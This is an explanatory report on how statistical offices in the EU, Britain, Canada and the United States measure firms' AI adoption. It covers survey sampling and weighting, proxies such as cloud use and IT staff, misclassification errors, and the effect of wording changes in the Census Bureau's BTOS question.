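# Measuring firms' AI and big-data adoption with survey questions

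## What does it mean to measure AI adoption with a survey, and why use proxies?

Governments and economists want to know how many firms use artificial intelligence, which firms these are, and whether AI changes what they produce and whom they employ. Few firms publish this information, so statistical offices ask for it in questionnaires. The headline figure is the adoption rate, the share of firms that count as AI users, which depends on the question asked, the population surveyed and the weighting used. In the European Union, the adoption rate rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal. Many studies have no survey answers about AI, so they use proxies, which are related facts that stand in for AI use, such as whether a firm employs IT specialists or buys cloud computing services (software, storage or computing power that it gets over the internet instead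 of running its own machines).

A hypothetical joinery with 30 employees rents cloud storage for its drawings, employs a technician to keep its computers running, and pays a monthly fee for a chatbot that answers customers' questions on its website. The Irish statistics office (CSO) lists chatbots as an example of AI in *Artificial Intelligence*, its release of 2025 results, so an Irish joinery could fairly say it has adopted AI. But the CSO's definition requires a technology such as text mining or machine learning. A cheap chatbot may only lead visitors through a fixed menu, and the owner may not know which kind she is renting.

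The word "adopted" is just as vague. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that researchers treat adopting AI, using it, investing in it and innovating with it as the same thing, and rarely state which of them their data record. Suppose the joinery cancels the chatbot, but two of its staff still draft price quotes with an AI assistant on their own phones. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report evidence that this happens in American firms, where workers can use AI without the firm adopting it, and firms can adopt it without their workers using it.

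### From a list of firms to a percentage

A business survey starts from a register, a statistical office's list of firms with each firm's industry and size. National offices in the EU use such registers for the yearly ICT survey of firms' use of information technology, which Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates. Eurostat (2025) reports a population of about 1.53 million firms with at least ten employees and self-employed persons, of which the offices surveyed 157,000 in 2025. The joinery is large enough to be in that population, but a workshop of six would be included only if its country had chosen to cover the smallest firms.

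About 83% of those 1.53 million firms have fewer than 50 people, and 3% have 250 or more. The CSO surveyed roughly 4,000 Irish firms in 2020. If Ireland had the EU's mix of sizes, a simple random sample of 4,000 would include about 120 large firms, too few to say much about large firms in any one industry. The offices therefore sort the register into cells, or strata, by industry and size and draw firms at random within each cell, which lets them sample large firms at a higher rate than small ones.

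The main American source, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), works on a different scale and asks firms about AI every two weeks. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a yearly sample of about 1.2 million businesses. Most strata combine sector and state, and the bureau draws the same percentage of businesses from each stratum. It splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each firm every twelve weeks.

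Most of the technology questions on these questionnaires are yes/no, and a yes can cover very different amounts of use. One enterprise can consist of several legal companies. Eurostat's *European businesses statistics compilers' manual for ICT usage and e-commerce in enterprises* (2023) sets the general rule that a yes from any one of them counts as a yes for the whole enterprise. A group of 3,000 people with a chatbot in one subsidiary therefore has the same entry in the data as the joinery or a group with AI in every department.

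Statistical offices weight firms' answers to estimate an adoption rate. A firm's weight is the number of firms in the register that it represents. Suppose a country has 970 small firms and 30 large ones, and the office surveys one small firm in ten (97) and every large firm. Ten of the small firms and 15 of the large ones answer yes. The raw share is 25 out of 127, or 20%. But each small firm represents ten and each large firm only itself, so the office estimates 10 × 10 + 15 × 1 = 115 users among 1,000 firms, or 11.5%. This is the firm-weighted rate, the kind that Eurostat generally publishes. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm by its number of employees. If every small firm has 20 and every large firm 1,000, the users employ 17,000 of the country's 49,400 workers, so the same answers give a rate of 34%.

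BTOS is voluntary, and Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, puts its response rate at about 10 to 15%. The Census Bureau adjusts for nonresponse by raising the weights of firms that replied so that they also represent those that didn't, matching firms by size and state and then by size and sector. It then divides the summed weights of the firms that gave a particular answer by the summed weights of all firms that answered the question. This works as long as firms that didn't reply use AI about as often as similar firms that did. If AI users are more likely to reply, the estimated rate will be too high. The margin of error won't include this bias because, as the Census Bureau warns, the standard error measures only chance variation between samples.

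### The concept and the indicator

These methods all work with recorded answers, but a recorded answer is only an indicator of the concept the researcher wants to measure, which is whether the firm uses AI. The indicator can differ from the concept even when the question is direct, that is, when it asks about AI by name or by a list of AI technologies. Goldschlag points out that specialised software may contain AI without the user knowing, in which case an honest respondent answers no. People's idea of what AI is also changes as the technology does. And a yes alone doesn't distinguish firms that use AI for one task from firms that use it for most of them.

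A proxy adds a further gap, between what the survey records and whether the firm uses AI. The joinery does rent cloud storage, and that fact is easy to check and probably well recorded. The error arises when a researcher treats it as information about AI. The joinery rented storage and employed its technician both in the year before it got the chatbot and in the year after, so the proxy data don't change when it adopts AI.

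### Why researchers use proxies anyway

Often, no survey data on AI exist for the years a researcher wants to study. The Census Bureau first asked about AI-related technologies, such as machine learning and machine vision, in its 2018 Annual Business Survey, and about AI itself in 2019. The EU averages quoted above begin in 2021. Anyone studying AI adoption in 2015 therefore has to use a proxy that statistical offices were already asking about that year.

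Even after statistical offices added AI to their questionnaires, they did not ask about it every year. Offices limit how long a survey may take firms to complete, so Eurostat has some questions asked only every second or third year. The 2022 EU survey covered IT specialists, security, robotics and the environment, but not AI. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) therefore gives EU averages of 7.65% for 2021, 8.06% for 2023 and 13.48% for 2024, with no figure for 2022. Adoption seems to have changed little between 2021 and 2023, so skipping 2022 probably did little harm. If the survey had left AI out in 2024 instead, the published series would have jumped from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, and readers could not have told when the rise began. The American series also has gaps, and its results come out late. The Annual Business Survey had AI modules in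 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, and the 2023 answers, about use in 2020 to 2022, came out only in the autumn of 2024.

Researchers also want long panels, which follow the same firms for years, so that they can compare a firm's productivity before and after it adopts AI. Hainsworth (2023), in *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?*, shows how hard this is with official data. The 2019 British survey included questions about AI and covered 6,468 firms, but only 457 firms were in the sample every year from 2015 to 2019, mostly because the sample is small relative to the register and a firm is seldom drawn five times in a row. Because the AI questions existed only in 2019, Hainsworth had to assume that a firm using AI in 2019 had used it since 2015, which means that no firm in the panel switches from non-user to user. Hainsworth therefore checked the findings with a proxy based on questions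 included in both 2015 and 2019, about whether the firm used big data from sources such as smart devices, geolocation or social media.

Researchers can also measure firms' AI activity without a survey. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, reviews the available sources and argues that they capture different things: inventing AI or using it, building it in-house or buying it, what firms do or what investors believe they do. Patents record invention, so they miss firms that only buy AI. Job adverts and résumés show whether a firm is hiring people with AI skills. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) uses 180 million job vacancies and the job histories of 535 million people. Annual reports show what listed companies tell their shareholders. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption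 in S&P 500 Firms*, extracted the paragraphs that mention AI and scored each company from 1 (no mention of current use) to 5 (AI at the core of strategy and financial results). The joinery has no patents, advertises for joiners and has no shareholders to report to. For firms like it, which make up most of the register, a survey is often the only source, so researchers have to rely on proxies in years when the survey has no AI question.

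### Counting the errors

The table below uses invented numbers for 100 firms to show how much error a proxy can introduce. Twenty of the firms use AI, close to the EU level in 2025, and the proxy is whether a firm buys cloud services.

| | Buys cloud services | Does not buy them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Does not use AI | 34 (false positives) | 46 | 80 |
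| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A false positive is a firm that the indicator counts as an AI user but that doesn't use AI. The joinery was a false positive until it rented the chatbot. A false negative is an AI user that the indicator misses. In this example, the proxy finds 16 of the 20 AI users, or 80%. But it counts 50 firms as users, and only those 16, or 32%, use AI.

A stricter proxy makes different mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 18 of the 100 firms employ an IT specialist, and that ten of those 18 use AI and eight don't. Then 56% of the flagged firms are users, and the proxy's adoption rate of 18% is very near the true 20% because the ten users it misses and the eight non-users it flags almost cancel out. A proxy can therefore give nearly the right adoption rate for a country and still misclassify 18 firms in 100, which matters a good deal when comparing users with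 non-users.

The share of flagged firms that use AI also depends on how common AI is. Write *u* for the share of all firms that use AI, *h* for the share of users that the indicator finds, and *f* for the share of non-users that it wrongly counts. Then

share of flagged firms that use AI = *uh* / (*uh* + (1 − *u*)*f*).

In the cloud example, *u* is 0.20, *h* is 0.80 and *f* is 34/80, or 0.425, which gives the 32%. If *u* is instead 0.08, about the EU level in 2021, and *h* and *f* stay the same, the share of flagged firms that use AI falls to 14%, so about six in seven are false positives. This is a problem because researchers most need a proxy for the early years, when few firms used AI.

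To fill in such a table with real firms, a researcher needs a survey that asked about both AI and the proxy in the same year. The rows still come from firms' answers to the direct question, which can be wrong. If the joinery's owner does not think of her chatbot as AI and answers no, the table will list the firm as a false positive even though the proxy was right.

### Stand-in, predictor, control

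How much these errors matter depends on how researchers use the indicator. When researchers use it as a stand-in for the missing answer about AI, the firms they call "AI users" are really firms that buy cloud services. Every false positive and false negative then puts a firm in the wrong group of the comparison.

When the indicator is used as a predictor, it helps explain which firms use AI, so the data must also include firms' answers about AI. Hainsworth asks whether British firms that employ IT specialists, train them or use the cloud were more likely to be using AI in 2019. The same equation includes the big-data variable as a predictor, although the paper also uses that variable as a substitute for AI use. The design is cleaner when the predictors are measured before adoption. Castellacci lists a French study in which Lo Turco and Sterlacchini used firms' characteristics from 2018 to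 study which firms adopted AI for the first time in 2020.

When the indicator is used as a control, it is included alongside AI in an equation that explains another outcome, usually productivity. Firms that use AI tend to be well equipped in other ways, so without a control the estimate would attribute the effect of all their equipment to AI. The 34 firms with cloud services but no AI make cloud use a poor proxy for AI, but they are useful here because they can be compared with the 16 firms that have both.

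## What do the questionnaires ask about cloud, IT staff, training, data and AI?

Much of what researchers know about technology in European firms comes from the EU's ICT survey. Each year the European Commission issues a legal list of the facts that national offices must collect. Eurostat writes a matching model questionnaire, which the offices translate and adapt. The 2026 list, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025), has 72 mandatory items and 41 optional ones, many of them on topics such as web sales and invoicing.

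The legal list contains only short labels. STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025) is a convenient source for the wording that respondents see, because Luxembourg's statistics office publishes its form in English. Firms that refuse to answer, or knowingly answer wrongly, risk a fine of €251 to €2,500. STATEC wants the ICT manager or a senior colleague in the ICT department to fill in the form, and rules out anyone whose only responsibilities are in accounting. At the joinery, the technician would have to do it, and although the technician knows the computers well, they may never have seen the contract for the chatbot.

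If a firm answers early in the questionnaire that nobody there has internet access for business purposes, it skips all the questions on data, cloud and AI.

### Cloud services

STATEC defines cloud computing as ICT services used over the internet that meet four conditions: they run on the provider's servers, the customer can easily scale them up or down, the customer can use them on demand without dealing with a person at the provider after setup, and the customer pays for them. Firms answer yes or no when asked whether they use any paid cloud services.

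A firm that answers yes then answers ten more yes/no questions about email, office software, accounting software, software for managing resources across departments, software for managing customer relations, security software, database hosting, file storage, computing power for the firm's own programs, and a platform for developing and testing applications. The joinery ticks file storage and a software company that runs its whole product on rented servers ticks several boxes, but both give the same answer to the first question.

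The 2026 list has an eleventh service, AI software that generates text, images, video, audio or code. The Norwegian form, Statistics Norway's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises* (2026), includes a note instructing respondents to ignore AI features embedded in other software. The new item is a problem for researchers who use cloud services as a proxy for AI, because a paid subscription to a text generator now explicitly counts as both. To separate them, a researcher can count a firm as a cloud user only if it ticks at least one of the other ten services. Deleting the eleventh item is not enough, because a firm with only that subscription has already answered yes to the opening question.

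The two questions also treat free tools differently. Statistics Norway asks AI users how they acquired their software, and the options include closed-source software used "free of charge or for a fee", with ChatGPT as an example. A firm whose only online tool is a free chatbot can therefore count as an AI user and still answer no to the question about cloud services.

### IT specialists and training

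Luxembourg's 2025 form has no questions about IT staff or training, because the EU left both off its list that year. They returned in 2026. Statistics Norway asks a yes-or-no question about whether the enterprise employs ICT specialists. It defines them as people "for whom ICT is the main job", such as those who develop, operate or maintain systems or applications.

The joinery's technician counts as a specialist. If the bookkeeper looked after the computers on Friday afternoons instead, the joinery would answer no. The form has no question about how many specialists a firm has or what they do, so a firm with one person who resets passwords gives the same answer as a firm with a team of machine-learning engineers.

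Firms that buy in their expertise also answer no. An optional question can identify them by asking whether the firm's own employees (including those at a parent or affiliated company) or external suppliers did its ICT work in the previous year. Other items ask whether the firm tried to recruit specialists and whether it had hard-to-fill vacancies.

The training question has two parts, one for ICT specialists and one for other employees. Each asks whether the firm provided any type of training to develop ICT-related skills during the previous calendar year. The form doesn't record the subject, so a half-day on spreadsheets can count the same as a course in machine learning.

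Statistics Norway tells firms to tick "No" for specialist training if they had no specialists, so a "No" can mean either that a firm didn't train its specialists or that it had none. If 18 of 100 firms employ specialists and nine of those train them, the data will contain 91 noes, 82 of them from firms with nobody to train. A researcher who compares "trains its specialists" with "doesn't" across all 100 firms is mostly measuring whether they have specialists at all. Restricting the comparison to the 18 firms with specialists solves this but leaves a much smaller sample.

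### Data analytics

STATEC defines data analytics as the use of "technologies, techniques or software tools" to find patterns and trends in data and so make better decisions. The data can come from inside the firm or from suppliers, customers or government. Firms answer one yes/no question on whether their own employees do data analytics and another on whether an outside organisation does it for them.

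Firms whose own employees analyse data then answer questions about eight data sources: transaction records, customer data, social media, web data, location data from portable devices or vehicles, smart devices and sensors, government open data, and satellites. The definition of data analysis sets no minimum for the amount of data or the difficulty of the method. If the joinery's owner puts last year's quotes into a spreadsheet to see which jobs made money, she could fairly answer yes.

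### AI technologies and purposes

The direct question comes as a list. STATEC first describes AI as systems that use technologies such as text mining, computer vision or machine learning to produce, for instance, predictions or decisions "with varying levels of autonomy". It then asks for a yes or no to each of eight technologies:

- analysis of written language, such as text mining
- speech recognition
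- generation of written or spoken language or programming code
- generation of pictures, video or sound
- recognition of objects or people in images or video
- machine learning for data analysis
- automation of workflows or help with decisions
- physical movement of machines that act on their surroundings, such as autonomous robots and drones

Eurostat counts a firm as an AI user if it says yes to at least one of the listed technologies. The questionnaire doesn't separately ask whether the firm "uses AI". Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 8% of EU firms in the 2021 survey used at least one technology and 3% used at least two. More than half of the users therefore reported only one technology, so the adoption rate depended heavily on which technologies were listed.

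Firms that report using AI then say what they use it for. The 2025 form lists seven purposes: marketing or sales, production or service processes, business administration or management, logistics, ICT security, accounting or finance, and research and development. The examples under marketing include chatbots "based on natural language processing for customer support", a condition the joinery's owner can't check. She can easily answer yes to an earlier question about whether the firm's website has a chat service, because it covers "a chatbot, virtual agent or a person replying to customers". Because the question is that broad, a yes is weak evidence of AI.

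Firms that use none of the eight technologies are instead asked whether they have ever considered using any. Only those that have are asked about possible reasons for not using AI, including cost, lack of expertise and doubts about the legal consequences. The percentage citing each reason therefore depends on whether it is calculated among the firms that saw the question or among all non-users. If 80 of 100 firms don't use AI, ten of them have considered it, and six of those ten cite a lack of expertise, the six are 60% of the firms that saw the question and 7.5% of the non-users.

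### Which firms, and at what time

Every country surveys firms with ten or more people. Insee's *Survey on information and communication technologies usage and e-Commerce in enterprises* (2026) also documents a separate French survey of smaller firms. The industries covered include manufacturing, energy, construction, trade, transport, hotels, information services, real estate, professional and administrative services, and computer repair. Agriculture, mining, schools and hospitals are excluded. Countries can choose to include banks and insurers, but the main EU rate leaves them out regardless.

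The questions on cloud services and AI refer to the time of the survey, while those on training refer to the previous calendar year. The 2026 data therefore cover training in 2025 and AI use in early 2026. Having the earlier year's training data helps a little when using training to predict AI use, but a firm that reports AI in 2026 may have started using it in 2023, before the training took place.

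Even "the time of the survey" varies between countries. Statistics Denmark's *ICT usage in enterprises* (2026) asks firms to describe their situation in January 2026 unless a question says otherwise, whereas Finland's results are for the spring. A few months made little difference in the EU between 2021 and 2023, when adoption rose by less than a percentage point. But adoption in Germany has just risen by 11 points in a year, and at that rate a three-month difference in timing changes the result by almost three points.

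### How surveys in Britain, Canada and the United States differ

The UK Office for National Statistics' e-commerce survey was the British counterpart of the EU survey, and its main results likewise cover firms outside finance with ten or more employees. The 2019 data that Hainsworth used cover IT specialists, training, cloud services, big data and AI, so researchers can cross-tabulate every proxy with AI use in the same firms.

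Statistics Canada's Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use covers firms with as few as five employees. It lists AI as a single item in a long list of technologies that also includes cloud computing. The European list names speech recognition, so it gives more help to respondents who don't think of that technology as AI.

The Annual Business Survey in the United States includes firms with as few as one paid employee, and its technology module asks how much they use each technology. The 2018 edition offered a scale from no use, through testing, to use in more than 25% of production or services. The 2019 edition asked how much the firm had used AI from 2016 to 2018. A scale gives more information than a yes or no, but researchers have to decide whether testing counts as use. If 90 firms in 100 report no use, four are testing and six are using a technology, the adoption rate is 10% if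 testing counts and 6% if it doesn't. Because the 2019 question covers three years, it also includes firms that tried AI and gave it up, which a question about current use would leave out.

| Survey | Main items on technology | Period the answers describe | Firms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ICT survey, 2025 | Paid cloud services, data analytics, eight AI technologies, AI purposes | Time of the survey | 10 or more employees and self-employed persons; most industries outside finance |
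| EU ICT survey, 2026 | As in 2025, plus IT specialists and training; AI purposes optional | Time of the survey; previous year for training | As in 2025 |
| UK e-commerce survey, 2019 | Cloud services, IT specialists, training, big data, AI | 2019 | Main results: 10 or more employees, outside finance |
| Canada, Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use | One list of technologies, including cloud computing and AI | Survey year | 5 or more employees, private sector |
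| US Annual Business Survey, 2019 technology module | AI, cloud services, robotics, specialised software and equipment | 2016 to 2018 | At least one paid employee |

### How the items have changed

Before the EU had a list of AI technologies, its big-data questions covered a small part of AI. *Big data analysis by NACE Rev.2 activity*, AllThatStats' copy of Eurostat's labels, lists the old items. Firms reported the source of their data, such as social media or smart devices, and their method of analysis, with machine learning as one of the options. The statistics could therefore include a firm that used machine learning on its big data, but not one that only used speech recognition to take dictation.

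The EU's AI series starts with the 2021 survey, which listed seven technologies. By 2025 the list had an eighth, the generation of pictures, video and sound, and the item on generating language also covered programming code. The change from "big data" to "data analytics" came between those two surveys. Eurostat's description of the 2023 survey refers to data "utilisation, sharing, analytics and trading".

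Much else changes from year to year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1883* (2024) made the question about the purposes of AI use mandatory for 2025 and the question about how firms acquired their AI optional. For 2026, the Commission made the acquisition question mandatory and the purposes question optional. It also rewrote the acquisition question. The 2025 options covered software that firms had developed, modified or bought ready to use, with no obvious option for firms that used a free chatbot without modifying it. The 2026 version includes one. The new categories can't extend the earlier series, in which 53% of AI users in 2021 had bought ready-to-use commercial software.

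The list for 2027 may change again by dropping the questions on data analytics. Europalov's *Europeisk næringslivsstatistikk* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU legislation, reproduces the list's preamble, which mentions cloud computing and AI but leaves out data analytics, which the 2026 preamble included. A preamble explains why the data are needed and doesn't determine which questions firms will get, so the analytics questions may still be there.

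### What rotation and redefinition do to a time series

Rotating questions between years leaves gaps in the published series and limits which facts researchers can combine. The 2025 EU survey covered AI but not IT specialists, the reverse of 2022. To find out whether AI users in 2025 employed specialists, researchers have to find the same firms in a neighbouring year's survey. Most small firms won't be there because statistical offices rarely sample them, so the matched sample will consist largely of big companies. The 2026 survey is more useful for this purpose because it covers cloud services, specialists, training, analytics and AI on one form.

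Redefining a survey item can do more harm than omitting it, because the series appears to continue. Suppose that 15 of 100 firms analyse big data, 35 analyse data of any kind, and no firm changes what it does from one year to the next. If the office asks about big data in the first year and about any data in the second, the reported share rises from 15% to 35%. A study that compares each firm with its own past would then wrongly count 20 firms as new adopters.

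When Eurostat revises a question, it gives the new version its own code in the database. This breaks the series and leaves empty cells in the tables, which is inconvenient but prevents users from accidentally combining data from two different questions.

Researchers can sometimes repair such a break. The analytics question still has separate items for social media, location data and smart devices, so they could get closer to the old big-data measure by counting only the firms that tick at least one of those. The match would be loose because the new definition no longer requires the data to be big. Asking the same firms both versions in one year would be better, because it would show directly how many say yes to one and no to the other.

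The longer AI list is easier to adjust for, because a researcher with access to individual answers can drop the new item and recalculate the rate. If 20 firms in 100 use at least one of the eight technologies, and six of them generate pictures but only one of those six uses nothing else on the list, the rate for the other seven technologies is 19%. The addition of programming code to the language item is harder to undo, because a firm that uses AI only to write code and a firm that uses it to write letters both answer yes.

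A series can also break when the questions stay the same. In 2025 the Greek statistics office, ELSTAT, changed the unit it surveys from the legal unit to the enterprise, which may combine several legal units, and warned that the results were not directly comparable with those for 2024. Suppose ten of 100 legal units use AI. Twenty of the 100 belong to five enterprises with four units each, and one unit in each of the five uses AI. The other 80 are separate enterprises. Counting enterprises instead of legal units gives ten users out of 85, so the rate rises from 10% to 11.8% without any new adoption.

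### The current level

The EU rate rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) confirms the 2025 figure. Rates differ widely between countries. The Polish news agency PAP (2025), reporting Eurostat's results, gives 42.0% for Denmark and 5.2% for Romania in 2025.

Some national offices have already published results for 2026. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% in 2025, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). That 11-point increase is larger than the EU average's 6.5-point rise in 2025. Finland's rate rose even faster, to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

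Eurostat had not published an EU-wide rate for 2026 by 5 December. Countries had until 5 October to send in their data, and Eurostat normally releases the results in the first three weeks of December or in January. It calculates an EU average once it has data from countries that make up at least 60% of the EU population and 55% of the member states (at least 15 of the 27). It doesn't estimate data for missing countries, so the first average can change as late data arrive. The average will be well above 20% unless rates in the rest of the EU have moved very differently from those in Germany and Finland.

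## How much does the wording of the AI question change the answer?

Researchers judge a proxy by comparing it with firms' answers to a direct question, so the wording of that question affects their judgment. The Census Bureau changed the AI question in BTOS, a survey it runs every two weeks, twice between November 2025 and October 2026. After the first change, the share of American firms answering yes rose from about 10% to about 17%.

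Suppose 50 of 100 firms buy cloud services. Under the old wording, ten firms say they use AI, and eight of those ten (an invented figure) buy cloud services. Under the new wording, 17 say they use AI, and 14 of those buy cloud services. The share of cloud buyers that count as AI users rises from 16% to 28%, which makes cloud use look like a much better proxy for AI use even though no firm has changed what it buys.

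### From production to any business function

BTOS first asked about AI in September 2023. The question was whether firms had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and it gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. In November 2023, 3.8% of firms said yes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). Even in the information sector, only 13.8% did.

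If the joinery were in Ohio, its owner would have found this question hard to answer. Neither her chatbot nor her staff's AI assistant helps make staircases, which suggests a no. But her chatbot is a virtual agent, which is one of the question's examples. An owner will probably answer no if she reads the question closely and yes if she skips to the examples.

The rate reached about 7% in early 2025 and about 10% that autumn. From 17 November 2025, the bureau asked instead about AI use in "any of its business functions". The two versions cover the same two-week period, give the same examples and differ only in scope, as software developer Simon Willison shows in his blog post *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). In the first round with the new wording, 17.3% of firms said yes, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running tabulation of the Census files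 by the American data consultancy Kent Applied.

Some of that rise was probably real growth. A government shutdown stopped data collection from 6 October to 16 November, so the last round with the old wording began eight weeks before the first round with the new one. Under the old wording, the rate had risen by about three points in roughly seven months, so eight weeks at that pace would add a little less than one point.

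For twelve weeks from 17 November, the questionnaire also included a long supplement on AI, and firms saw on the first page that the survey had questions about their use of AI. Firms that used AI may have been more willing to continue. When the supplement ended, the national rate in Kent Applied's table fell from 18.9% to 17.5%, the largest drop in the series.

The bureau contacts each panel every twelve weeks, so the published rates also allow a steadier comparison of each panel with itself. The six panels' rates rose by an average of 1.0 points between their round with the supplement and their next round without it, then by 1.9 points over the following twelve weeks. The supplement may have inflated the first rates by up to a point, or adoption may have sped up in the spring. Even if real growth and the supplement each added a full point, about five of the seven points would be due to the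 wording.

A researcher with access to individual firms' answers could settle this more exactly. Under the twelve-week rotation, the bureau contacted the same firms on 17 November as in late August, when it used the old wording. The researcher could count how many of them switched from no to yes, and check what those firms used AI for.

### Why the bureau changed the question

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the original question was about using AI to produce goods or services, as opposed to simple tasks such as drafting emails. A firm that used a chatbot only for correspondence was therefore supposed to answer no. The question left out much of what firms do with generative AI, and the bureau had already decided to cover more of it in the supplement.

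The U.S. Census Bureau prepared the supplement with cognitive interviews, in which an interviewer watches a respondent fill in a questionnaire and asks how they understood it. In its *Generic Information Collection Request*, the bureau planned up to 30 interviews in two rounds, so that staff could revise the questions after the first round and test them again. Under its interview script, the *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), interviewers ask what artificial intelligence means to the respondent, whether a longer definition would help, what records the respondent would check, and whether a colleague could have answered better.

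The script includes a check for firms that use AI without thinking of it as AI. If respondents said that their employees hadn't used AI, the interviewer showed them the next question, which was about generative AI and named ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and asked whether seeing it would change their previous answer. The joinery's owner might well change their answer if they think of ChatGPT as a website and of AI as something in factories.

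The interviews ended on 20 June 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's request for approval of the final supplement, *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), lists the resulting changes. The bureau covered more business functions, added questions about employees' own use, and split a confusing item on technologies and applications into two. The request doesn't report how many people changed their minds when they saw the product names.

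These interviews are weaker evidence for the new main question than for the supplement. The main question tested was still about producing goods or providing services, and the plan called for little probing of the main questions in general. The bureau also gave priority to companies that had already reported using AI, and recruiters approached few that had reported none. Firms that use AI but report none are the most likely to misunderstand the question. With thirty interviews, the bureau could find misunderstandings but not estimate how common they are.

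### What the break cost

The bureau cannot join its old and new series exactly, because the ratio of any use to use in production may have been different in 2023, when few firms had tried generative AI, than in late 2025. If the ratio was the same, multiplying the old rates by 17.3/10, or 1.73, would convert them to the new measure, and the 3.8% of November 2023 would become 6.6%.

The ratio also varies with firm size. Willison averaged six survey rounds at a time for each size group. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by early 2026. That is a factor of 2.5, compared with about 1.8 for all firms averaged the same way. Large firms have marketing, finance and personnel departments that can use AI outside production, which may be why the broader question raised their rate more.

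The wording affects both the overall adoption rate and how far large firms appear to be ahead. Large firms led the average by about two percentage points under the old question and by about twelve under the new one. A study of firm size and AI would have found a modest relationship using data up to September 2025, but a strong one if repeated a few months later.

Willison became interested after Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart in September 2025 that showed AI use among large American companies falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. On the broader question, the rate for large firms rose to 40.7% by October 2026. The summer dip may have been noise or a real retreat from using AI in production, but the chart couldn't show whether the same companies were starting to use AI in their offices.

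The bureau could have avoided most of this by giving the old question to a random half of firms for a few rounds. The supplement offers a partial substitute. Firms answered yes, no or "don't know" for each of 15 business functions, including producing goods and providing services (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025). A researcher could count the firms that said yes to either of those two and get something close to the old measure. The match would be imperfect because the supplement covered six months and the old question two weeks.

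### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

The second change, which was unrelated to measurement, took effect with the collection that began on 19 October 2026. BTOS now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The bureau attributes the new wording to Executive Order 14434, which the Trump administration issued in September.

| Collection | What firms had to say they used | Share answering yes |
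|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to early October 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.8% in November 2023, about 7% in early 2025, about 10% at the end |
| 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 17.3% at the start, 24.6% at the end |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

At first sight, the new name made almost no difference. The fall from 24.6% to 24.2% is well within the usual movement between rounds. Comparing each panel with its own previous round also suggests little effect. The two panels that have answered under the new name rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points, while the twelve such comparisons within the sample that ended in July 2026 range from 0.2 to 2.4 points.

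The new name could still have had a small effect. The national rate rose by 2.8 points in the ten weeks between late July and early October. If it had kept rising at that speed, the first two rounds with the new name would have been at about 25.2% and 25.7%, roughly 1 point and 0.7 points above the actual results. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the new name or a natural slowdown caused the shortfall.

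The "SI" version also lists business uses as examples instead of four technologies: data analysis, generative tools for marketing, product design or coding, virtual agents for customer service, forecasting or pricing, and computer vision for quality control. It is unclear from Willison's post whether the examples changed with the name or in an earlier revision. If they changed together, the comparison combines two effects that probably work in opposite directions. The joinery's owner might hesitate over "Super Intelligence" but then recognise her chatbot under customer service. If the examples changed earlier in 2026, they may account for part of that year's rise.

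The new name may also have made firms less sure of their answers. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share choosing "do not know" rose after the change and stands at 13.9%, though it adds that nobody has established a link with the renaming. Many firms were already unsure in the last round before the change. In health care and social assistance, 27.6% said yes and 63.0% said no in that round, so about 9% gave neither answer.

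The published rate includes the unsure firms in its denominator. Of all firms, 25% said yes and 13.9% were unsure, so users make up 29% of the firms that gave a definite answer. Even if every yes and no is correct, the true rate could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the unsure firms use AI, to 39%, if all of them do. A researcher who checks a proxy against BTOS has to either count the unsure firms as non-users or leave them out. If they are counted as non-users, some firms that the proxy correctly identifies as users will be recorded as false positives.

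### The American rate by European standards

Before the bureau broadened its question, European data could be used to guess how the change would affect the answers. Alexander Bick and four co-authors used EU firms' answers about what they used AI for to make the American rate comparable with the European one. They summarise the work in the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

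Among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production processes, compared with 35% in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes and 23% in accounting. The share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production, and countries that rank high on one measure tend to rank high on the other.

In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% of American firms said they used AI in producing goods or services. The EU average for production was about 4%, and only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. Bick and his co-authors applied the European relationship between AI use in production and AI use for any purpose to the American 7%. They projected that 34% of American firms would be using AI for some purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands.

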